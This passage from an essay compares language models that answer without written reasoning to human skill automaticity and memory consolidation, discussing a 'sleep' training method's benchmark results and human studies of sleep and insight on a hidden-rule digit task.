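Effort is harder to compare between people and models. Psychologists often test whether a skill takes effort by giving people a second task, on the assumption that an automatic skill leaves attention free. Conway-Smith and West (2023), in *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition*, point out that theories of System 1 and System 2 lack a clear definition of effort. If effort means the amount of computation used, a model's immediate answers to easy and hard questions of the same length take equal effort.

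Conway-Smith and West also argue that the two systems are ends of a spectrum, not opposites. In the general model of the mind they use, both systems depend on working memory. Fast thinking always involves if-then rules, but it can also draw on retrieved facts. Calling an immediate answer "System 1" therefore doesn't distinguish Anderson's explanation from Logan's.

People apply the labels "System 1" and "System 2" to language models inconsistently. Roitman's guide for engineers, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token at a time, and reserves "System 1" for models that make a decision in one or a few passes. Yu, Xu and colleagues use "System 1" for a language model that answers without intermediate text. Both uses describe how a system produces its output, so neither shows whether it reasoned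 internally.

### When the problem is unfamiliar

Tsilivis and colleagues compare their networks' poor performance on unfamiliar inputs to human automaticity, which can make people careless when conditions change. Logan gives the example of a driver who is deep in conversation and, out of strong habit, drives to the office instead of the intended restaurant. The counting networks probably failed for a different reason, since the unfamiliar inputs produced totals that were rare in training.

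When the people in the alphabet experiment met new letters, they slowed down and counted again, which these networks couldn't do. If a model must answer at once, the same lack of transfer shows up as wrong answers. The closest match to the human case is the network that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on a mixture of short and long working, because it could still write out every total when prompted to. Comparing a model's answers on new problems with and without written steps would show whether it has kept the slow procedure, which a no-CoT score alone can't show.

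Logan's and Anderson's accounts each fit some of the results from models. A model that has memorised old competition answers resembles Logan's adults, who remember the answers to sums they once had to work out, although the model may never have worked out the answers it remembers. But GPT-2 Small can't have learned nine-digit multiplication this way, because there are far too many possible products to store. Anderson's idea of a compressed general procedure fits this case better, but the small network that Bai and colleagues examined used column sums that had never appeared in its written working, so it had not simply merged the steps it had practised.

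## How far does the comparison with memory consolidation hold?

Some researchers compare a model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning steps to a brain that has consolidated a memory. During consolidation, new memories become stable and come to depend on different brain systems. In this comparison, text the model has just read or written is like a new memory, and its parameters are like a consolidated one.

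The idea comes from the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995. Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland updated it in 2016. A memory store that changes a lot after every experience learns quickly, but new memories overwrite old ones. A store that changes slowly keeps old memories and picks up what many experiences have in common, but it can't retain something that happened only once. According to the theory, the brain solves this problem by having one store of each kind.

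According to *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013), the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, takes in new information while an animal is active. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, receives it later, during periods of inactivity such as sleep. The transfer is thought to depend on replay, in which cells in the hippocampus repeat the firing sequence of a recent experience at higher speed, and each repetition trains the neocortex a little more.

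### Context, parameters and further training

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) match the parts of this theory to parts of a language model. A model's context is all the text it can currently read, including its own reply so far.

| Role | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast store for particular episodes | Hippocampus | Text in the context |
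| Slow store for general knowledge | Neocortex | Parameters |
| Transfer from fast to slow | Replay, especially during sleep | Further training |

They study human behaviour. They model a person as an actor with something like a language model in their head, so the match is an assumption of their theory, not a discovery about language models.

They also apply the comparison to reasoning. Slow thinking corresponds to a long chain-of-thought, and fast thinking to a short one or an immediate answer. If one step often follows another, the network absorbs the sequence as a habit. But they don't expect the habit to preserve every step. People may skip some, replace a hard one with a hunch, or start from an answer and look for reasons afterwards.

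Leibo and colleagues discuss a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The immediate answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but working through the equations gives 5 cents. They suggest that the wrong answer may come from a habit formed on simple subtraction problems. If so, a person who gives that answer has consolidated a different procedure from the one they would write out.

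The comparison is weakest for the transfer. The brain consolidates memories on its own, but ordinary use of a language model doesn't change its parameters. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past and the immediate present but form no lasting new memories. A model could work out 12 × 34 in writing for a million users and still be no better at answering without writing out the steps, unless its developer trained it on those solutions.

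The context is also a poor match for the hippocampus, which keeps memories after an experience is over. A chain-of-thought disappears when the conversation ends, which makes it more like working memory. Leibo and colleagues' formal model includes a separate memory bank, and the actor retrieves old entries from it into its current context.

### Deleting a memory

An earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), describes a thought experiment called a "virtual lesion". Suppose someone has come across the fact that Paris is the capital of France several times. At first they remember it only through particular episodes, such as reading it in a book or hearing it on television. If we delete their memories of those episodes, they can no longer name the capital. But if we wait until the fact has been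 absorbed into the network before deleting the same memories, they can still name it. Similarly, people with damage to the hippocampus keep memories that they consolidated before the damage.

This suggests testing written reasoning by measuring how well a model performs without the steps, both before and after the training that supposedly consolidated them. GPT-2 Small passed this test on nine-digit multiplication in Deng and colleagues' experiments, but Qwen3-8B failed it on competition problems in He and colleagues' experiments.

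I think the comparison with Paris fails here. The fact about Paris is the same every time someone needs it, so storing it once is enough. The intermediate results for 12 × 34 are 48 and 360, which are useless for the next multiplication. The model needs to keep the ability to produce such numbers, and that ability was already in its parameters, since it could write them out. Training changes whether the model can finish the calculation without writing out the intermediate results, but it doesn't move the procedure from a fast store to a slow one.

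A model that still answers correctly without chain-of-thought also doesn't show us what it has stored. If it immediately answers "5 cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle, it may have learned to solve the two equations in its layers, or it may have seen this famous puzzle many times. Raising the total from $1.10 to $1.30 would help distinguish these explanations, because the correct answer becomes 15 cents. Similarly, the virtual lesion shows that behaviour no longer depends on the deleted memory, but not what has replaced it.

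### A model that sleeps

Behrouz and colleagues built a training method around the analogy. Their model has several blocks of parameters, some of which change often and others rarely, and it alternates between taking in new data and "sleeping". The first phase of sleep is memory consolidation, which happens just before a fast-changing block is due for an update that could erase what it has learned:

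1. The system calculates the update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new parameters to a slower block.
3. It trains only these new parameters, so that the model with the update imitates the model without it.
4. It applies the update and clears the temporary parameters that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

In part of the third step, the new model is trained to imitate the old one. The old model writes a passage, and the new one is given the beginning and has to continue it. The reward is γ × r_sem + (1 − γ) × r_abs. r_sem is 1 if a separate model judges that the two continuations mean the same, and 0 otherwise. r_abs is 1 − z/L, where z is the number of edits needed to turn one continuation into the other and L is the length of the longer one, but it drops to 0 if z is above a threshold. Suppose both continuations are 20 tokens long, differ by five edits and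 mean the same. With γ at 0.5, the reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.875.

This exercise rewards the new model for writing what the old one wrote, so if the old model writes out its reasoning, the new one learns to do so too. Deng and colleagues did the opposite when they deleted the reasoning steps.

In the second phase, called "dreaming", the model writes its own training examples about material it has recently seen, while randomly chosen parts of the network mix in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the most promising examples and a few random ones, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for examples that make the copy better at the task.

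The method seems to help with overwriting, the problem the brain's two stores are supposed to solve. When models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang one after the other, those that relied on their context alone lost most of their gains. A version with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

For mathematics, Behrouz and colleagues tested only the consolidation phase. These results are for Qwen3-8B, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. HMMT is a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. Self-distillation uses a version of the model given a correct solution to train a version without it.

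| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.8 | 68.1 | 42.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 76.4 | 68.1 | 44.9 |
| Self-distillation | 76.6 | 67.4 | 45.1 |
| Sleep | 79.2 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Sleep without the imitation exercise | 76.8 | 67.9 | 45.0 |
| Sleep without the reward for meaning | 78.9 | 69.2 | 44.5 |
| Sleep without new parameters | 78.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 |

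Sleep scored highest among the full methods on all three contests, and did so again with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, but the margins are small. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so a lead of 2.6 points is less than one problem. The researchers write that every component helps, although dropping the reward for meaning raised the AIME 2025 score by 0.2 points. That difference could easily be chance, and so could several of the others.

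None of these scores measures answers without written steps. The original model's 73.8% matches Qwen3-8B's score in thinking mode in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so it was almost certainly reasoning at length in writing. The results suggest that sleep slightly improved the model's written reasoning, but they don't show that any of that reasoning moved into its parameters.

In the paper's closest thing to a deletion test, the model studied a passage and then answered questions about its facts with the passage removed. It got 31.9% right before studying and 33.4% after ordinary training on the passage. With both phases of sleep and four levels of memory, it got 48.9%, but only 35.7% without dreaming. The full method scored 46.2% when the model had to learn 200 passages together.

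Further training doesn't automatically consolidate even facts. Training on the passage itself barely helped, while training on the model's own rewritten versions of it helped a good deal. We also can't tell how much of the passage the model retained, because the comparison doesn't include its score with the passage in its prompt.

Self-distillation comes closer to a deletion test for reasoning, since the student has to work without text that the teacher can see. But the student normally still writes out its own reasoning. Behrouz and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that giving the teacher a lot of extra information could make the student express less uncertainty as it reasoned. The student improved quickly on familiar problems, but its accuracy on unfamiliar ones fell by up to 40%.

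### Sleeping on a hidden rule

Most research on consolidation tests whether people remember what they learned. *Sleep inspires insight* (Wagner, Gais and colleagues, 2004) instead tested whether sleep changes how people solve a problem. This makes it the closest human parallel to a model that no longer needs to write out its steps.

Participants saw strings of eight digits, made up of 1s, 4s and 9s, and had to reduce each string to a final answer using two rules. Two identical digits give that digit, and two different digits give the third digit. In the string 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4, the first two digits give 1. That 1 and the next digit, 4, give 9. That 9 and the next 4 give 1, and so on. The seven results are 1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1, 9, and the last one is the answer.

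Nobody told the participants that the last three results always mirror the three before them. The second result is therefore always the answer, and anyone who notices can stop there. Those who did cut their time per string from 8.7 seconds to 2.4.

Three groups of 22 people practised on 90 strings and came back eight hours later for up to 300 more. Thirteen (59%) of those who slept between sessions discovered the hidden rule, compared with five (23%) of those who stayed awake at night and five of those who stayed awake during the day. Two other groups of 20 did the task without earlier practice, one in the morning after sleep and one in the evening, and five people in each found the rule. Sleep therefore seems to have acted on what people had already learned about the task, rather than just making them more alert.

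Among those who slept, people who never found the rule responded 206 milliseconds faster after the night than before it, while those who later found it responded only 29 milliseconds faster. So getting faster at the old procedure was a different effect from finding a new one, and Wagner and colleagues argue that the two depend on different memories. They suggest that replay between the hippocampus and the neocortex reorganised what people knew about the task, but they measured only behaviour and sleep stages, not replay.

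Later studies are less clear. *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection* (Vickrey and Lerner, 2023) used the same task with a 12-hour gap. Four of 22 people could describe the rule after normal sleep, compared with none of 25 who had stayed awake (p = 0.09, one-tailed). Eight people in the sleep group and four in the wake group took the shortcut, whether or not they could describe it, which is not a significant difference either. The direction matches the original result, but the study was too small to settle much.

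Researchers also disagree about which kind of sleep matters. Verleger and colleagues, who include two members of the original team, point to deep slow-wave sleep. *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments* (Löwe, Petzka and colleagues, 2025) describes a nap study in which Lacaux and colleagues found that light sleep helped instead. In that study, 83% of people who reached only N1, the lightest stage of sleep, discovered the rule, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who went on to the deeper N2 stage.

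Löwe and colleagues tried to repeat this with a different task, in which the colour of moving dots began to indicate the correct response. Their preregistered prediction failed. After N2 sleep, 86% of people discovered the hidden cue, compared with 64% after N1 sleep and 56% of those who stayed awake. Only the difference between N2 and waking was significant. They describe the overall evidence on whether sleep helps insight as inconclusive.

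Sleep may not be necessary, since Craig, Ottaway and Dewar (2018) found in *Rest on it* that quiet rest while awake also helps. Sleep may not help with every kind of problem either. In *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* (2026), people who had failed to solve a riddle tried again after a break. Four of 20 solved it after staying awake, one of 20 after non-REM sleep and five of 44 after REM sleep, the stage most associated with dreaming. These differences were not significant.

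Even if the original result is right, the people who found the hidden rule had noticed a regularity that let them skip five of the seven steps, rather than consolidating all seven. They would pass the deletion test, because they get the right answer with most of the steps missing, but they do it with a shortcut. The shortcut fails if the last digit of the example is changed to 1, because the seven steps then give 1, while someone who stops at the second result still answers 9.
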